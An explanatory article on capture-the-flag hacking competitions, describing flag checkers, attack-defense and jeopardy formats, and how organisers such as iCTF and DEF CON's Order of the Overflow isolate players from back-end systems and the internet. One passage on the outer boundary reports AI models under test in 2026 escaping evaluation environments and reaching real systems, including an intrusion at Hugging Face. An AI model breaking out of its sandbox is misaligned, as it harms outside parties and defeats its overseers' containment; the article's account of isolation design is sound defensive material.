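# Capture-the-flag competitions: how they keep players apart from the systems that run the game

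## What a capture-the-flag competition is, and its two sides

A capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, is a contest in breaking into computers. Its organisers build systems with deliberate security flaws and put a secret string, the flag, inside each one. A player who breaks in finds the flag and submits it as proof to earn points. The player may be a person, a team or, in the tests that AI developers and government institutes run on new models, an AI agent.

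The game began at the fourth DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, which InfoconDB's *DEF CON 4* dates to 26–28 July 1996. *Shell We Play A Game?* (Trickel, Disperati and colleagues, 2017) says that players in the early contests all attacked one machine running vulnerable programs written for the event. CTF Wiki, a community handbook, says that the games up to 2001 had no clear rules and that teams brought their own targets, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared machine.

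### The path of one flag

The University of California, Santa Barbara has run a game called iCTF since 2003. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) explains the game's flags with an invented example, a small social network where a user logs in with a password and posts a status. Every team gets a machine running an identical copy of the network, including its flaws.

The game runs in rounds, or ticks. From time to time, the organisers' program, called the checker (or "scorebot" in some games), logs in to each team's copy of the service like any other user and posts a fresh flag as that user's status. The organisers tell the teams the username, so that attackers know whose status to look for, but keep the password secret. The checker later logs in again and reads the status back. If the flag is there, the service still works and its owners have not tampered with the flag.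 The owners should not be able to tell the checker's visits from other teams' traffic, or they could keep the service working only for the checker.

Reading the flag back matters a good deal. After the 2011 DEF CON finals, a player commenting on *Defcon 19 CTF* (2011), an account of the event by the rival team Routards, complained that the checks had ignored the flags for the third year running. He wrote that the rational thing for a team to do was to move its services to another machine that held no flags.

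A rival team has the username but no password, so it needs a flaw that makes the service reveal the status anyway, perhaps a page that doesn't check who is asking. The team then sends the string to the organisers' submission server, which looks it up in a database and credits the team if the flag is still valid. At the 2018 DEF CON finals, a flag was a string of 48 letters and digits. Each stolen flag earned one attack point, according to *A New Order for a New Era* by Order of the Overflow, the group that ran those finals. A team also earned a defence point for each of its services that was not exploited during a tick in which other teams' copies were.

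When a tick ends, a new flag replaces the old one. Ticks typically last 60 to 180 seconds, according to *A Comparison of Hosting Techniques for Online Cybersecurity Competitions* (Maggioni and Galletta, 2024), so teams automate their break-ins and repeat them all day. Flags also expire. In 2011 the submission server was often down, and the team Routards lost a large number of stolen flags that expired before the server came back.

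### Two formats

In an attack-defense CTF like this one, each team defends its own copy of some services while attacking the other teams' copies. The more common format is the jeopardy CTF, a set of separate puzzles, each with its own flag and points. Players solve them at their own pace, usually over two or three days, and interact little with one another. In 2014 Vigna and colleagues counted only 8 interactive games among the top 50 on CTFtime, the site where the community lists its competitions. DEF CON traditionally uses an online jeopardy round to select teams for an attack-defense final.

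Some jeopardy puzzles are files, such as a program to take apart, that players download and work on using their own computers. Others are live programs on the organisers' machines, and only these create a problem of isolation.

Attack-defense games are harder to run, partly because players look for weaknesses in the rules as well as in the software. The simplest defence is to switch the service off, so organisers have to test and score availability, as Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Capture The Flag?* (2016) explains. The group, which took over the DEF CON game in 2013, also describes what players call "superman defenses", which are general-purpose protections that block attacks without anyone having to find and repair the flaw. One example is hiding the flags in memory behind a layer of virtualization. Ruling out such defenses took the organisers considerable effort.

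### Front end and back end

Either format has a front end, meaning everything players are meant to touch, and a back end, meaning everything only the organisers should control.

| Part | Side | What it does | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Front end | Run the flawed programs and hold the flags | Organisers in a jeopardy game; usually each team, for its own copy, in an attack-defense game |
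| Submission page | Front end | Accepts flags from players | Organisers; players only use it |
| Scoreboard | Front end | Shows the standings | Organisers; players only read it |
| Flag storage | Back end | Records which flags are valid | Organisers |
| Checkers | Back end | Plant flags and test services | Organisers |
| Score database | Back end | Records submissions and points | Organisers |
| Management tools | Back end | Start, stop and reset targets | Organisers |

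Real software is divided in roughly this way. CTF Gameserver, which runs the attack-defense game FAUST CTF, has a web part for registration and scores, a controller that tracks the current tick and the flags due to be planted, and a checker that connects to the teams' machines.

In web development, "front end" means the page in the browser and "back end" the server behind it. In a CTF, the front end can also include a target's web server, database and operating system, if players are meant to take them over. In the 2017 iCTF, each team had full administrator rights on its own machine, so Trickel and colleagues treated all of those machines as hostile. They kept the game's central database on a private network that neither the teams' machines nor the internet could reach. For jeopardy games, Maggioni and Galletta advise against putting the competition website and the puzzles on the same host,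 because trouble with a puzzle could damage the scores.

Players may not attack every system they can touch. The systems they are authorised to attack are called the scope, which normally includes only the targets. In ENOWARS, another attack-defense game, players may attack only the rival teams' target machines. *Running a successful CTF*, from the makers of rCTF, a platform for hosting such contests, includes model rules that forbid players to attack the competition's infrastructure or guess flags by brute force. MITRE, an American non-profit, also puts its own tools and infrastructure out of scope in its eCTF contest. At DEF CON in 2018, Order of the Overflow said it would be grateful to anyone who reported a flaw in the infrastructure and would expel anyone who attacked it.

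### Letting attackers in

A CTF organiser invites hundreds of strangers, many of them very good at attacking computers, to run programs on the organiser's machines, which most security work aims to prevent. The organiser sets puzzles that players solve by taking over a program on the organiser's server. In the talk *Capture the Flag*, Genovese (2016), a founder of Legitimate Business Syndicate, described the players as people who love "breaking rules, voiding assumptions, and infiltrating infrastructure".

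Eastes, who helped to run the game at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, gives an organiser's working rule in *Capturing all the flags in BSidesSF CTF by pwning our infrastructure* (2017). Players should be able to do more or less anything, provided they do not interfere with other teams, damage the puzzle, or reach anything out of scope, such as other flags and the scoreboard. The organiser therefore has to leave a real vulnerability in the puzzle while protecting everything around it.

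Competitions usually isolate players with software, and the strength of that isolation depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system that gives every other program its access to memory, files and the network. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. A player who takes over everything inside it, including the kernel, still has to break through the software that runs it to reach another virtual machine on the same computer. A container is a lighter option, an isolated set of processes that shares a kernel with other containers on the same machine. That kernel keeps the containers apart, so a flaw in it can expose all of them.

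Containers are popular because they use fewer computing resources than virtual machines. Giving each puzzle its own virtual machine means running another copy of the operating system for each one, an overhead that Maggioni and Galletta say organisers almost never accept. Maggioni and Galletta also give a server running containers 3 out of 3 for isolation and security, the same mark as a platform that offers virtual machines. But Leszczyński (2018), writing for the Polish computer-emergency team CERT Polska in *Technical aspects of CTF contest organization*, says containers "were not designed for running untrusted code", and his team put its riskier puzzles inside a further layer of confinement. Eastes notes that people do not generally regard containers as a substitute for virtual machines, though his team decided to trust them.

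The warnings deserve more weight than the equal scores, because Maggioni and Galletta's score combines isolation with network filtering, logging and protection against floods of traffic. They expect a container to confine an intruder only if the organisers have packaged and deployed the target properly. Even then, a player with an unpublished kernel flaw is harder to confine.

A cluster is a group of machines that run containers under one management system, often Kubernetes. The small BSidesSF team chose a cluster because it saves labour. The management system has a control interface for starting, stopping and inspecting containers. This interface belongs to the back end, but the targets run on the machines it manages. Anyone with sufficient credentials for the interface controls every container in the cluster.

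### Three boundaries

A CTF has to keep players separate from the back end and from each other, and keep the game separate from the outside world.

In February 2017, a player breached the back end of the BSidesSF game, in which more than 500 teams took part. A flaw in an early web puzzle exposed credentials for the cluster's control interface, and these gave him control of the whole cluster. He could have read the flags of most of the other puzzles without solving them. Eastes reports that he told the organisers instead and did not spoil the game.

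The boundary between players depends on the format. Jeopardy players should not be able to affect each other. CERT Polska's extra layer caps the resources of each connection, so a player who floods a puzzle with runaway processes mostly disrupts only their own connection. Attack-defense players are supposed to break into each other's services, but only through flaws in those services. At the 2011 DEF CON finals, a team of five instead gained full control of several rivals' "jails", an older relative of the container, and locked one rival, Routards, out of its own. Routards soon got back in because the system kept restoring the original login keys. In his slides *A Brief History of CTF*, the veteran player Jordan Wiens connects the escape with a kernel flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that its developers announced the following month. The intruders still lost the contest because their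 own services kept failing the availability checks.

Players can gain access to each other's machines without an attack. Shortly after iCTF 2017 began, many teams found that they could fetch the login key to another team's machine as well as their own. The organisers had renumbered the teams when moving them from a registration server to a game server, but the players' browsers still had the old numbers. Trickel and colleagues thought the only real fix was a fresh copy of the entire game, which they built while play continued and switched to after eight hours.

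The outer boundary protects people who never agreed to play. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn eCTF players that attacking systems beyond those the competition allows may violate state or federal law. The 2017 iCTF platform kept all network traffic inside a private section of Amazon's cloud so that attacks could not hit outside machines. In the summer of 2026, AI models under test crossed the outer boundary and reached real systems. In July, for example, an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved an OpenAI evaluation environment.

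### What the game copies from professional work

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find. CTF players practise the middle of that job, in which they find a flaw and turn it into a working attack while staying within an agreed scope.

In a capture-the-flag competition, the organisers choose the target and make sure that it has a flaw. Vigna and colleagues tell organisers to verify that each flaw is exploitable in practice, and Leszczyński describes scripts that repeatedly broke into CERT Polska's own puzzles to confirm that they were still solvable. A tester facing a real system can search for weeks, find nothing, and never learn whether there was a flaw to find. A real system also contains no flag to confirm that an intruder has succeeded.

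Stealth hardly matters either. Nobody monitors a jeopardy puzzle for attacks, so a clumsy, easily detected attack scores as well as a quiet one. Stealth matters somewhat more in attack-defense games, because defenders read the traffic and can block an attack they notice, or copy it and use it themselves. Even then, a team whose attack is discovered loses some points but stays in the game.

Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe, all experienced organisers, wrote in *The Order of the Overflow*, their bid to run the DEF CON game from 2018, that CTFs had barely explored long, planned campaigns such as the 2015 break-in that nearly destroyed the company Hacking Team. They wanted players to have to break into one service after another to reach a flag. But they thought large real-world programs make poor puzzles, because players get lost in code unrelated to the flaw.

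## iCTF: a university game in which the organisers' checks look like ordinary traffic

The University of California, Santa Barbara had already tried a planned campaign of that kind in its own game, iCTF. In 2008 each team faced a private copy of a small company network and had to break into its machines in order, starting with a web server and ending with a simulated bomb. *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions* (Childers, Boe and colleagues, 2010) presents this as the first real departure from the attack-defense design iCTF had used since 2003. The older design is the one that spread, inspiring university games such as CIPHER and RuCTF.

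iCTF grew quickly. Vigna and colleagues count 7 teams in 2003, 39 in 2008 and 123 in 2013. The history on iCTF's own website gives fourteen teams for 2003 but names only seven institutions, so the lower figure may be a count of universities.

After 2007 the rules changed nearly every year. In 2009 teams competed to take over the browsers of 1,024 simulated users, and in 2012 and 2013 they handed their attacks to the organisers, who ran them on a schedule. Vigna and colleagues say the underlying platform stayed the same throughout, which fits the attack-defense editions but can't be quite right for 2008, when teams had no machines of their own to defend.

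### The parts of the platform

In iCTF, players submit stolen flags through a website that also shows the standings, gives hints and has a place to chat. A central database stores the state of the game, and players cannot reach it directly.

The organisers' own programs don't query that database directly either. They send it a limited set of requests through a web interface. One year the organisers let every component query the database itself, and each change to how it stored data broke somebody's code. They also tried pushing game updates from the database to the other components, but had to restart the database whenever this failed. Now each component fetches updates when it needs them. The organisers made these changes for reliability, though a short list of permitted requests is also easier to defend than an open database.

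Players who cannot reach the database can still affect the scores by sending input to programs that change them. The 2009 game included a bank, run by the organisers and supposedly free of flaws, where teams collected money stolen from the simulated users. Money counted for a quarter of the final score. One team discovered that it could drain its rivals' accounts by transferring negative amounts, and told the organisers. Programming errors in the database also produced wrong scores that year. The organisers could correct the scores because they had logged every transaction. Vigna and colleagues recommend recording each score change as a new entry and never overwriting earlier ones.

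Other organisers can download the platform, but the team behind FAUST CTF had trouble getting it to run and did not want to build a large game on software it didn't entirely understand. The team began writing its own system in 2015.

### One live flag among many

In 2008 the organisers tried judging break-ins by hand. Teams emailed a report of each one, and about ten organisers, who were also looking after the network, soon fell behind. Childers and colleagues concluded that scoring has to be automatic. Flags make automatic scoring possible, as long as attackers can get a flag only by breaking into a service and the defending team can protect it only by repairing that service.

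Vigna and colleagues divide each entry in a service into a flag id, which identifies the entry; a token, the secret that gives legitimate access to it; and a flag, the string to steal. In their social network, these are a username, a password and that user's status. Whoever writes the service also writes two small programs for the checker. The first takes all three values and stores the flag, and the second takes the flag id and token and retrieves the flag.

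Suppose that one team's copy of the network has four accounts, each with a password that the checker keeps:

| Username (flag id) | Status (flag) | Where it came from | Worth points now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alder | t5Rk9w | Checker, many ticks ago | No, expired |
| birch | Q2mz7L | Checker, this tick | Yes |
| cedar | x8Vd3p | Checker, as a dummy | No |
| dahlia | J6nf1c | Checker, as a dummy | No |

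The live flag then goes through these steps:

1. The checker makes up the username birch, a password and a fresh flag, then logs in to the service and posts the flag as birch's status.
2. The organisers tell the rival teams that birch is the user to look for.
3. After a random delay, the checker logs in as birch again and reads the status back.
4. A rival team runs its attack program. The program starts with the username but no password, so it has to use a flaw in the service to get the status.
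5. The team submits the string, and the organisers award points if it matches the live flag.

In between, the checker posts and reads the dummy statuses in the same way. A rival who steals cedar's status has broken into the service but earns nothing, because the attack has to work on the user the organisers chose.

The defenders run the machine and can read everything the service has stored, but nothing there marks birch as the account with the live flag. If they overwrite the statuses to make them useless to thieves, the checker reads back the wrong string and records the service as "non-functional", as distinct from "down", which means the checker could not connect. They can't block the live flag in outgoing traffic because they don't know which string to search for. They have to protect all four accounts, which in practice means finding the flaw.

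A defender could still learn the username. Every rival knows it, so a friend on another team could pass it on, and the defender might notice that attacks keep targeting birch. But knowing the username doesn't help much, because the status leaves the machine whether a thief or the checker reads it. The dependable difference is that the checker logs in with the right password, and a service that requires the password for every reading has fixed its flaw.

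The flags also have to resemble data that the service normally handles. *Hosting a Hacking Challenge*, Pimenidis's paper for the Chaos Computer Club's 2005 congress in Germany, gives the example of a mail server. The checker should deliver and collect the flag as an email, instead of logging in to the machine separately and leaving the flag in some undocumented place. Pimenidis adds that flags must not follow a pattern that players could work out, since a team could then submit flags it never stole.

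ENOWARS uses much the same scheme. Its *Playing a CTF* explains that some services accept a token from the checker, while others generate one and return it.

### Hiding the checker in the crowd

A team that answered only the checker would earn full marks for availability and lose no flags, without fixing any flaws. Pimenidis says that games strictly forbid this, but that such rules are difficult, perhaps impossible, to enforce when the teams are on different continents. A team usually has to appoint one of its own people as a referee, and the organisers log all traffic in case they need to investigate. Teams are much less tempted to break the rule when the checker's requests look like ordinary traffic.

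The most obvious clue that traffic comes from the checker is the sender's address, which every packet carries. The router between the teams can replace that address before passing the packet on, and it records the change so that the reply reaches the real sender. This is called address translation, and home routers do something similar when several devices share one internet connection. In the 2014 iCTF, the checker's connections appeared to come from other teams, chosen at random and constantly changing. By 2017 the organisers had made all traffic, including the checker's, appear to come from the router, as ENOWARS also does. A defender who blocks the router's address therefore blocks the checker too.

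Disguising checks as ordinary traffic is older than iCTF. In *Defcon Capture the Flag*, Cowan, Arnold and colleagues describe playing in the 2002 DEF CON contest. The organisers hid the source of all traffic so that teams could not simply block their rivals, and they kept secret which services they would check. Cowan and colleagues had brought their own hardened server and spent about twelve hours trying to satisfy checks that they could not tell apart from attacks. They then put the organisers' original, vulnerable machine online, watched a check succeed, and copied what the check needed. They finished second. *DefCon CTF 2008 Overview* (2008), a player's account, also notes that nobody could use the source of traffic to tell a rival's attack from an organisers' check.

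The check that Cowan and colleagues eventually saw had ten steps, from creating a user to deleting that user. If the checker repeated such a routine at regular times, a team could learn to recognise it without looking at addresses. iCTF therefore adds a random delay before each of the checker's tasks. These delays could make the checker try to read a flag before it had finished posting it, and so wrongly mark the service as broken, so the software keeps those two tasks in order. In the 2017 version, the length of a tick also varies at random.

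The checker hides its real checks among dummy traffic. It posts and reads worthless flags, and it also uses parts of the service that have nothing to do with flags. In a social network, for example, it might create accounts and look at pages. This traffic also reveals when a team has damaged the service while repairing it.

In *Making a Game of Network Security*, an account of a similar contest at Northeastern University in 2004, Dougherty explains why the checks need to imitate real users closely. If they test only a little of what a service does, a team can replace the service with a simple stand-in that passes the test. This would defeat the game even if the team did not know when it was being checked.

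The checks take a lot of computing power. When Trickel and colleagues tested their platform with 250 teams and ten services each, the checker had to run about 8,800 small programs per tick, or between three and four per service. Its machine couldn't finish in time, so the platform reported most services as down although they were working. The organisers moved the checker from 8 processors to 32, and for the real game used four checkers with 36 processors each.

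Even if the checker has the same address as the players and connects at irregular times, its software may build connections slightly differently from the players' software. Dreissig and Ruderich, in *Preventing Traffic Fingerprinting in Attack/Defense Capture the Flag Competitions*, point out that web requests are especially revealing, because programs differ widely in the descriptive fields they attach and the order of those fields. In FAUST CTF, a program in the organisers' network intercepts every connection, makes a new one to the target, and lets through only a limited set of fields on web requests. This makes the checker and the players look alike to the target, whatever software they use.

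It is hard to say how well the disguise works. Vigna and colleagues and Trickel and colleagues explain what their measures are for, but neither group reports testing whether a determined team could still pick out the checker. The players' accounts from DEF CON show that hiding addresses makes the checker difficult to pick out, but FAUST CTF's organisers evidently thought that hiding addresses was not enough.

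### A closed network with one router

The router that hides the players from one another also keeps them away from everyone outside the game. Pimenidis recommends a closed virtual private network (VPN) because an attack aimed at the wrong address could harm third parties. A VPN links distant computers through encrypted connections as though they shared a private network. All the game's traffic passes through one central server, where the organisers can control and record it.

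This nearly happened in 2008. The iCTF organisers had named their fictional terrorist company Softerror.com without checking whether a real business used the name. During the game, a team emailed to ask whether it was supposed to attack the website at that address, which turned out to be real. Childers and colleagues report that nobody had attacked it, because the game ran entirely inside a VPN whose addresses do not work on the public internet. The organisers therefore did not have to rely on every team asking first.

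Northeastern's game was less strict. Players could reach the internet to look up unfamiliar programs and download tools, through a gateway that dropped all traffic except web browsing and remote logins. This stops many kinds of stray attack, but a player who can visit a website can also attack it, and a filter that sorts traffic only by type cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary visit.

Within the closed network, the rules limit which machines players may attack. RabaCTF, a 2026 game, excludes players' own computers, the checker's server, the VPN and the router. ENOWARS allows attacks only on rivals' target machines and uses its network to enforce part of that rule. Each team's players connect through a separate VPN, and other teams cannot reach the devices on it. The organisers also keep the teams' machines disconnected from each other for the first hour, so that everyone has time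 to start the services and look for flaws before the attacks begin.

A restriction like this only works if players can't switch it off. In the 2017 iCTF, every team had full control of its own machine and could delete the instructions that sent all its game traffic through the router. But the firewall that blocked direct connections between teams was part of Amazon's cloud, outside the machines, so a team that tried to bypass the router would only have cut itself off. Similarly, in the 2008 game, teams had to disable a firewall on one of the machines as part of the puzzle, but a second set of firewall rules, on a computer they could not get into, kept them out of each other's networks.

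The weakness of this arrangement is its reliance on one router, which must record every open connection to deliver the replies but has limited memory. Pimenidis reports that address translation had already overwhelmed the central router in one game, leaving the network down for long periods. At Northeastern, the gateway's connection table filled up shortly after the start and stopped traffic, so the organisers enlarged the table to 20,000 entries.

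The 2017 iCTF failed in much the same way, this time because a team broke the rules. Eighteen hours into the 24-hour game, the router stopped accepting connections between teams. The organisers could not fix it and had to end the game early. Trickel and colleagues later found that one team had planted its own programs on nearly all of the 317 teams' machines and used them to flood a single rival with connections that were never properly closed. The router kept each connection in memory until it timed out. It limited how many new connections a team could start per second, but not how many could be open at once. In an earlier load test, 249 machines had connected repeatedly to a single victim. The router coped well and the victim kept responding, though very slowly, but the organisers had not tested anything closer to this kind of flood.

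The flood stopped the game for everyone by putting enough of the wrong traffic through the router, which players were supposed to send traffic through. It did not need to breach the database or any of the organisers' other machines.

### Separate accounts inside each machine

A team's machine in iCTF may run ten services, all with flaws. If they all ran under one user account and could open one another's files, a player who broke into the easiest service could collect the flags from the other nine. Vigna and colleagues therefore follow the principle of least privilege, giving each service its own account with access only to the files it needs. They do this partly for teaching reasons, since they want to reward teams that can attack many kinds of service rather than one.

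They also suggest preventing a service from changing its own program files. Otherwise an intruder could replace the service with a version that has a back door, and keep getting in after the defenders fixed the original flaw.

Pimenidis thought the worst outcome was a team gaining administrator rights on a rival's machine, because that team could then read every flag and destroy anything there. Even without those rights, a player might steal a service's flags and then delete them, which would keep them from other teams and make the victim fail its next check. iCTF's 2021 guide for players describes a remedy in which each service keeps its flags in a directory where programs can add files but not delete them. An intruder who takes over the service can still steal the flags but cannot remove them.

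By then the services also ran in separate containers. In their rules, RabaCTF's organisers allow for the possibility that a player will escape from a container, and ask anyone who does so not to lock teams out, disrupt essential services or break the other rules.

Separate accounts protect files, but they do not stop an intruder from using the machine's processor and network connection, which were almost all that the programs behind the 2017 flood needed.

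### Who hosts the machines

For most of iCTF's first decade, teams ran their own target machines. The organisers sent out an encrypted copy of the machine in advance and published the key when the game began, so all teams first saw the services at the same time. Because teams supplied their own hardware, the game could grow without the university buying a computer for each new team. However, teams had to get the machine working themselves, and Pimenidis warns that some will always fail to connect.

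A team that hosts its own virtual machine also controls the computer that runs it. The organisers therefore can't rely on restrictions they set up inside the virtual machine, and have to enforce the rules on the network.

When the organisers host the machines, teams have less to set up and everyone gets the same hardware, but the organisers have to pay for it. The 2008 game needed 160 machines, far more than the university could run as full virtual machines on its computers, so it used a form of container and fitted about 40 on each physical computer. All the teams' web servers shared one computer, and therefore one kernel. This made them easy to update, but a kernel flaw could have exposed the same stage of every team's network at once.

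The university hosted the machines again in 2012 and 2013 so that teams didn't have to. Vigna and colleagues found that hosting the game on a single computer becomes impractical beyond about a dozen teams. In 2017 the organisers moved to Amazon's cloud, where starting 326 virtual machines took more than three hours. Running the game for a day cost about $3,500, which Amazon covered. Cloud hosting let the organisers deal with the mixed-up login keys by building a second copy of the whole game while the first was running.

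Competitions still use both arrangements. In 2021 iCTF went back to having teams host their own machines, and ENOWARS gives players access to machines that its organisers run. FAUST CTF still sends each team a machine to host. CTFtime lists 140 teams for the 2025 FAUST CTF, and its entry for the next edition, on 26 September 2026, describes the same arrangement.

iCTF itself dropped the attack-defense format in 2023 and became a jeopardy contest for high-school and undergraduate teams. Its latest edition ran from 9 to 13 March 2026 and, according to ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026), included "agentic challenges" for the first time, a set of tasks built around AI agents.

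## DEF CON finals, 2018 to 2021: one cluster for the game and another for its administrators

Several people who had run iCTF later ran the DEF CON finals as members of Order of the Overflow, the group in charge from 2018 to 2021. According to the group's *OOO Philosophy*, Yan Shoshitaishvili had helped host seven editions of iCTF, and Adam Doupé (adamd) had hosted six. The group said little about its software while it ran the finals. It published the code on 16 February 2022, going by the date in *dcf-game-infrastructure-public*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects. *dcf-game-infrastructure*, the notes by adamd, hacopo and colleagues that accompany the code, explains that the design grew out of Doupé's work on the iCTF platform.

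In most editions of iCTF, each team controlled the machine it defended. At the 2018 DEF CON finals, the organisers, Order of the Overflow, controlled every team's machine. They announced this in the voice of a dictatorship, telling the teams to "Rejoice in acceptance." A team that wanted to fix a flaw sent in a patch (a changed version of the vulnerable program), and the organisers installed it.

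Twenty-four teams played in 2018 and sixteen in each of the next three years. Besides the attack-defense services, the finals included "King of the Hill" puzzles, which had no flags. Teams competed for the best solution, and the leaders earned points every tick.

### Two clusters

The group used two Kubernetes clusters. The game cluster ran the services that players attacked. The admin cluster ran the database, the page where teams submitted flags, and the programs that started each tick and planted the flags. A player who took over the whole game cluster would not gain control of the admin cluster. However, anyone who took over the admin cluster would also control the game cluster, because the organisers' programs needed permission to change things there.

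The organisers also stopped the vulnerable services from opening outbound connections. Attacks still worked, because the attacker opened the connection and the service sent the flag back in its reply. But a player who took over a service could not use it to attack machines outside the game.

This separation does less to protect flags that are already in place, because they have to be stored beside the vulnerable programs. A player who escaped from one container might have found other teams' current flags on the same machine. The scores and the list of valid flags were in the other cluster.

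With two clusters, the organisers could also add computers to one without changing the other. Capacity had been a problem because the group had to bring a small rack of computers to the conference. Order of the Overflow (2020) recalls that in 2018 one service used so much processor time under attack that the infrastructure had a "meltdown". In 2019 the organisers limited how fast teams could connect. In 2020, when the pandemic moved the finals online, the organisers added more machines.

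That year they also began giving each pair of teams a private copy of many services. With sixteen teams, a service could have 256 copies, one for each combination of attacker and defender. If team A flooded team B's service, it disabled only the copy that A was using, and team C could still reach B. Services that required teams to interact stayed shared. The organisers set each service to "private" or "shared", and flags ended up in the right copies only if this setting was correct.

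### What crossed between the clusters

At the start of each tick, a program called flagbot put a new flag into every service. Flagbot ran in the admin cluster and used Kubernetes' own management tool to write the flag into the game cluster. It could write the flag directly because the DEF CON organisers controlled the machines, whereas iCTF's checker had to pose as an ordinary user. The scoreboard showed teams where to look for the flag.

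A team uploaded its patch to a web page run from the admin cluster, and the organisers' programs tested it. If the patch passed, a new container running the patched service started in the game cluster. The new container had no valid flag, and flagbot would not plant one until the next tick. Order of the Overflow therefore used a second program, *fresh-flagbot*, which watched the game cluster for new containers and gave each one the current flag.

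Patches probably needed the most care of anything players submitted, because the organisers had to run them, whereas a flag is only a string to look up. Players submitted flags through the same web page, which passed them to the database. A stolen flag went from the admin cluster to a service, then to an attacker in the service's reply, and back to the admin cluster when the attacker submitted it, so a vulnerable service never needed a connection to the score database.

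Recorded traffic, which teams study for signs of rivals' attacks, passed through the organisers before it reached the players. Order of the Overflow's *pcapbot* picked up each new recording, kept the raw version and made an anonymised copy. It released the copy only if the organisers had decided to release traffic for that service.

In 2018 and 2019 the organisers waited until teams had exploited a service heavily before showing defenders its traffic, because they wanted players to find flaws for themselves instead of copying attacks. From 2020 attackers could choose between two entrances to each service: a normal one, whose traffic the defending team could see, and a "stealth" one, whose traffic it never saw. Using the stealth entrance halved the value of the flag. Almost every attack in the first half of the 2020 game was a stealth attack. The organisers found that flaws that were difficult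 to find but easy to exploit became extremely hard to defend against, because defenders could no longer learn about them from an attack.

King of the Hill results also came from the game cluster. Every tick, a program in the admin cluster read each team's result from the machines running the puzzles. Players could interact with those machines, so in principle a player who took one over could have changed a result before the program read it.

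### A record that only grows

As in iCTF, the programs in the admin cluster sent their requests to the database through a web interface and did not exchange messages with one another. adamd and colleagues give two reasons for this design. The organisers could update or enlarge one program without touching the rest, and they could test a program just by putting the database into a particular state.

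They made one exception, for patches. The database interface put each patch in a queue, and the testing programs took their jobs from there.

The organisers also never deleted or changed anything in the database. Systems they had used before stored each team's points as a number and updated it whenever the team scored. The new database stored events, such as a planted flag, a stolen flag or a King of the Hill ranking, and the organisers calculated the scores from those. Even a change in a service's status added a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

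Suppose that four teams play one service for six ticks, and the database records these thefts:

| Tick | Thefts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | North steals from South and from West |
| 2 | North steals from West; West steals from South |
| 3 | North and West both steal from South |
| 4, 5 and 6 | None |

As in the real game, each theft earns an attack point, and a team earns a defence point in any tick when rivals exploit other copies of the service but not its own. In tick 1, for example, North and East each earn a defence point. Suppose the scoring program has a bug and also awards defence points in the three quiet ticks.

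To combine the points, Order of the Overflow used this formula in 2021:

score = 350 × *a*/*A* + 350 × *d*/*D* + 300 × *k*/*K*

Here *a*, *d* and *k* are a team's attack, defence and King of the Hill points, and *A*, *D* and *K* are the highest totals that any team has in each category. (If the highest total is below 100, the formula uses 100, which the example ignores.) Without King of the Hill, the four teams score as follows:

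| Team | Attack points | Defence points with the bug | Score with the bug | Correct defence points | Correct score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 4 | 6 | 700 | 3 | 700 |
| South | 0 | 3 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 0 | 6 | 350 | 3 | 350 |
| West | 2 | 4 | 408 | 1 | 292 |

The bug puts West in second place instead of East. If the organisers had kept only running totals, they couldn't tell that three of West's four defence points came from quiet ticks. With the list of thefts, they can correct the program and rerun it from the beginning.

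They had to do this in 2018. The scoring program had miscalculated defence points for two days, according to Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*, which covers mistakes in the 2020 finals and earlier. A team called PPP alerted the organisers, who showed the team captains the faulty code and the corrected scores. According to a correction added to the 2018 rules, apparently about the same bug, the record of events was unchanged, the top six teams kept their places and some of the others moved.

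Players could also calculate the scores themselves. Order of the Overflow (2019) released all the event data and welcomed recalculations. In 2021 players could download the data during the game, after a short delay, and the organisers asked them to report any score that didn't match. *DEFCON CTF finals 2021 (whole game)* (Order of the Overflow, 2021) shows a running total of 18,570 stolen flags by round 329.

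### Wrong flags in 2018 and 2020

Recalculating helps only if the events were sound. On the last day of the 2018 finals, DEFKOR00T's captain told the organisers that his team had been exploiting one service for about 45 minutes and getting only flags full of zeroes. After the organisers fixed the fault, DEFKOR00T became the first team to score on that service, but the organisers could not retroactively award flags for the lost time.

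After that year's problems, the group wrote a program to look for stale flags, which are old flags left in a service after they stop earning points. As far as the organisers could remember, the program prevented any stale flags in 2019.

In 2020 the trouble came from a service called bdooos. The organisers had designed it for special hardware that each team would have in front of them. When the conference moved online, they set up the hardware in a university office instead. Two days before the game, pandemic restrictions closed the office to them, so they hurriedly adapted the service to run on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. Order of the Overflow concedes that it should have dropped the service then.

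The adapted service did not fit the rest of the system well because it was internally two services, a web page with information for the teams and the program they were supposed to attack. Another program carried flags from the web page to the program under attack, so the scoreboard gave the wrong location for the flag. When a team asked about it, the organisers posted a correction on the teams' web page but forgot to copy it to the other two announcement channels, and PPP missed it.

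A more serious error came just before the last of the game's four eight-hour shifts. The person who wrote bdooos merged in the latest version of the group's service template, and the merge wrongly changed the isolation setting from shared to private. Whoever loaded the new settings into the database didn't notice. Every program took its information from the database, so flagbot, the flag-planting program, put the flags into the wrong copies of the service, and players who broke into the right copies found only old flags.

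The organisers believed the stale-flag program was monitoring every service, but it was not running for all of them and missed the problem. They also did not retest planting flags, because it had worked in the previous shift.

The organisers then misread the players' complaints. For this one service, a team whose copy stopped working had its flag published to all the other teams as a penalty, and the published flags stayed visible after they had expired. Several teams had reported this in the third shift, and the organisers had decided that it was intended. When PPP complained about stale flags several hours into the fourth shift, the organisers assumed that PPP was seeing the same behaviour. About an hour later another team, A\*0\*E, sent a similar report, and the organisers replied with an announcement explaining how published flags worked. Eleven minutes after that, A\*0\*E wrote that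 it was exploiting the service and not getting flags, and the organisers started looking for a bug.

A\*0\*E won the finals with 970 points to PPP's 968, on a scale where the maximum of 1,000 requires leading in all three categories. If the leading attacker had stolen 3,000 flags, for example, a rival could have made up two points by stealing about 17 more. A fault lasting hours could easily have been worth two points to either team.

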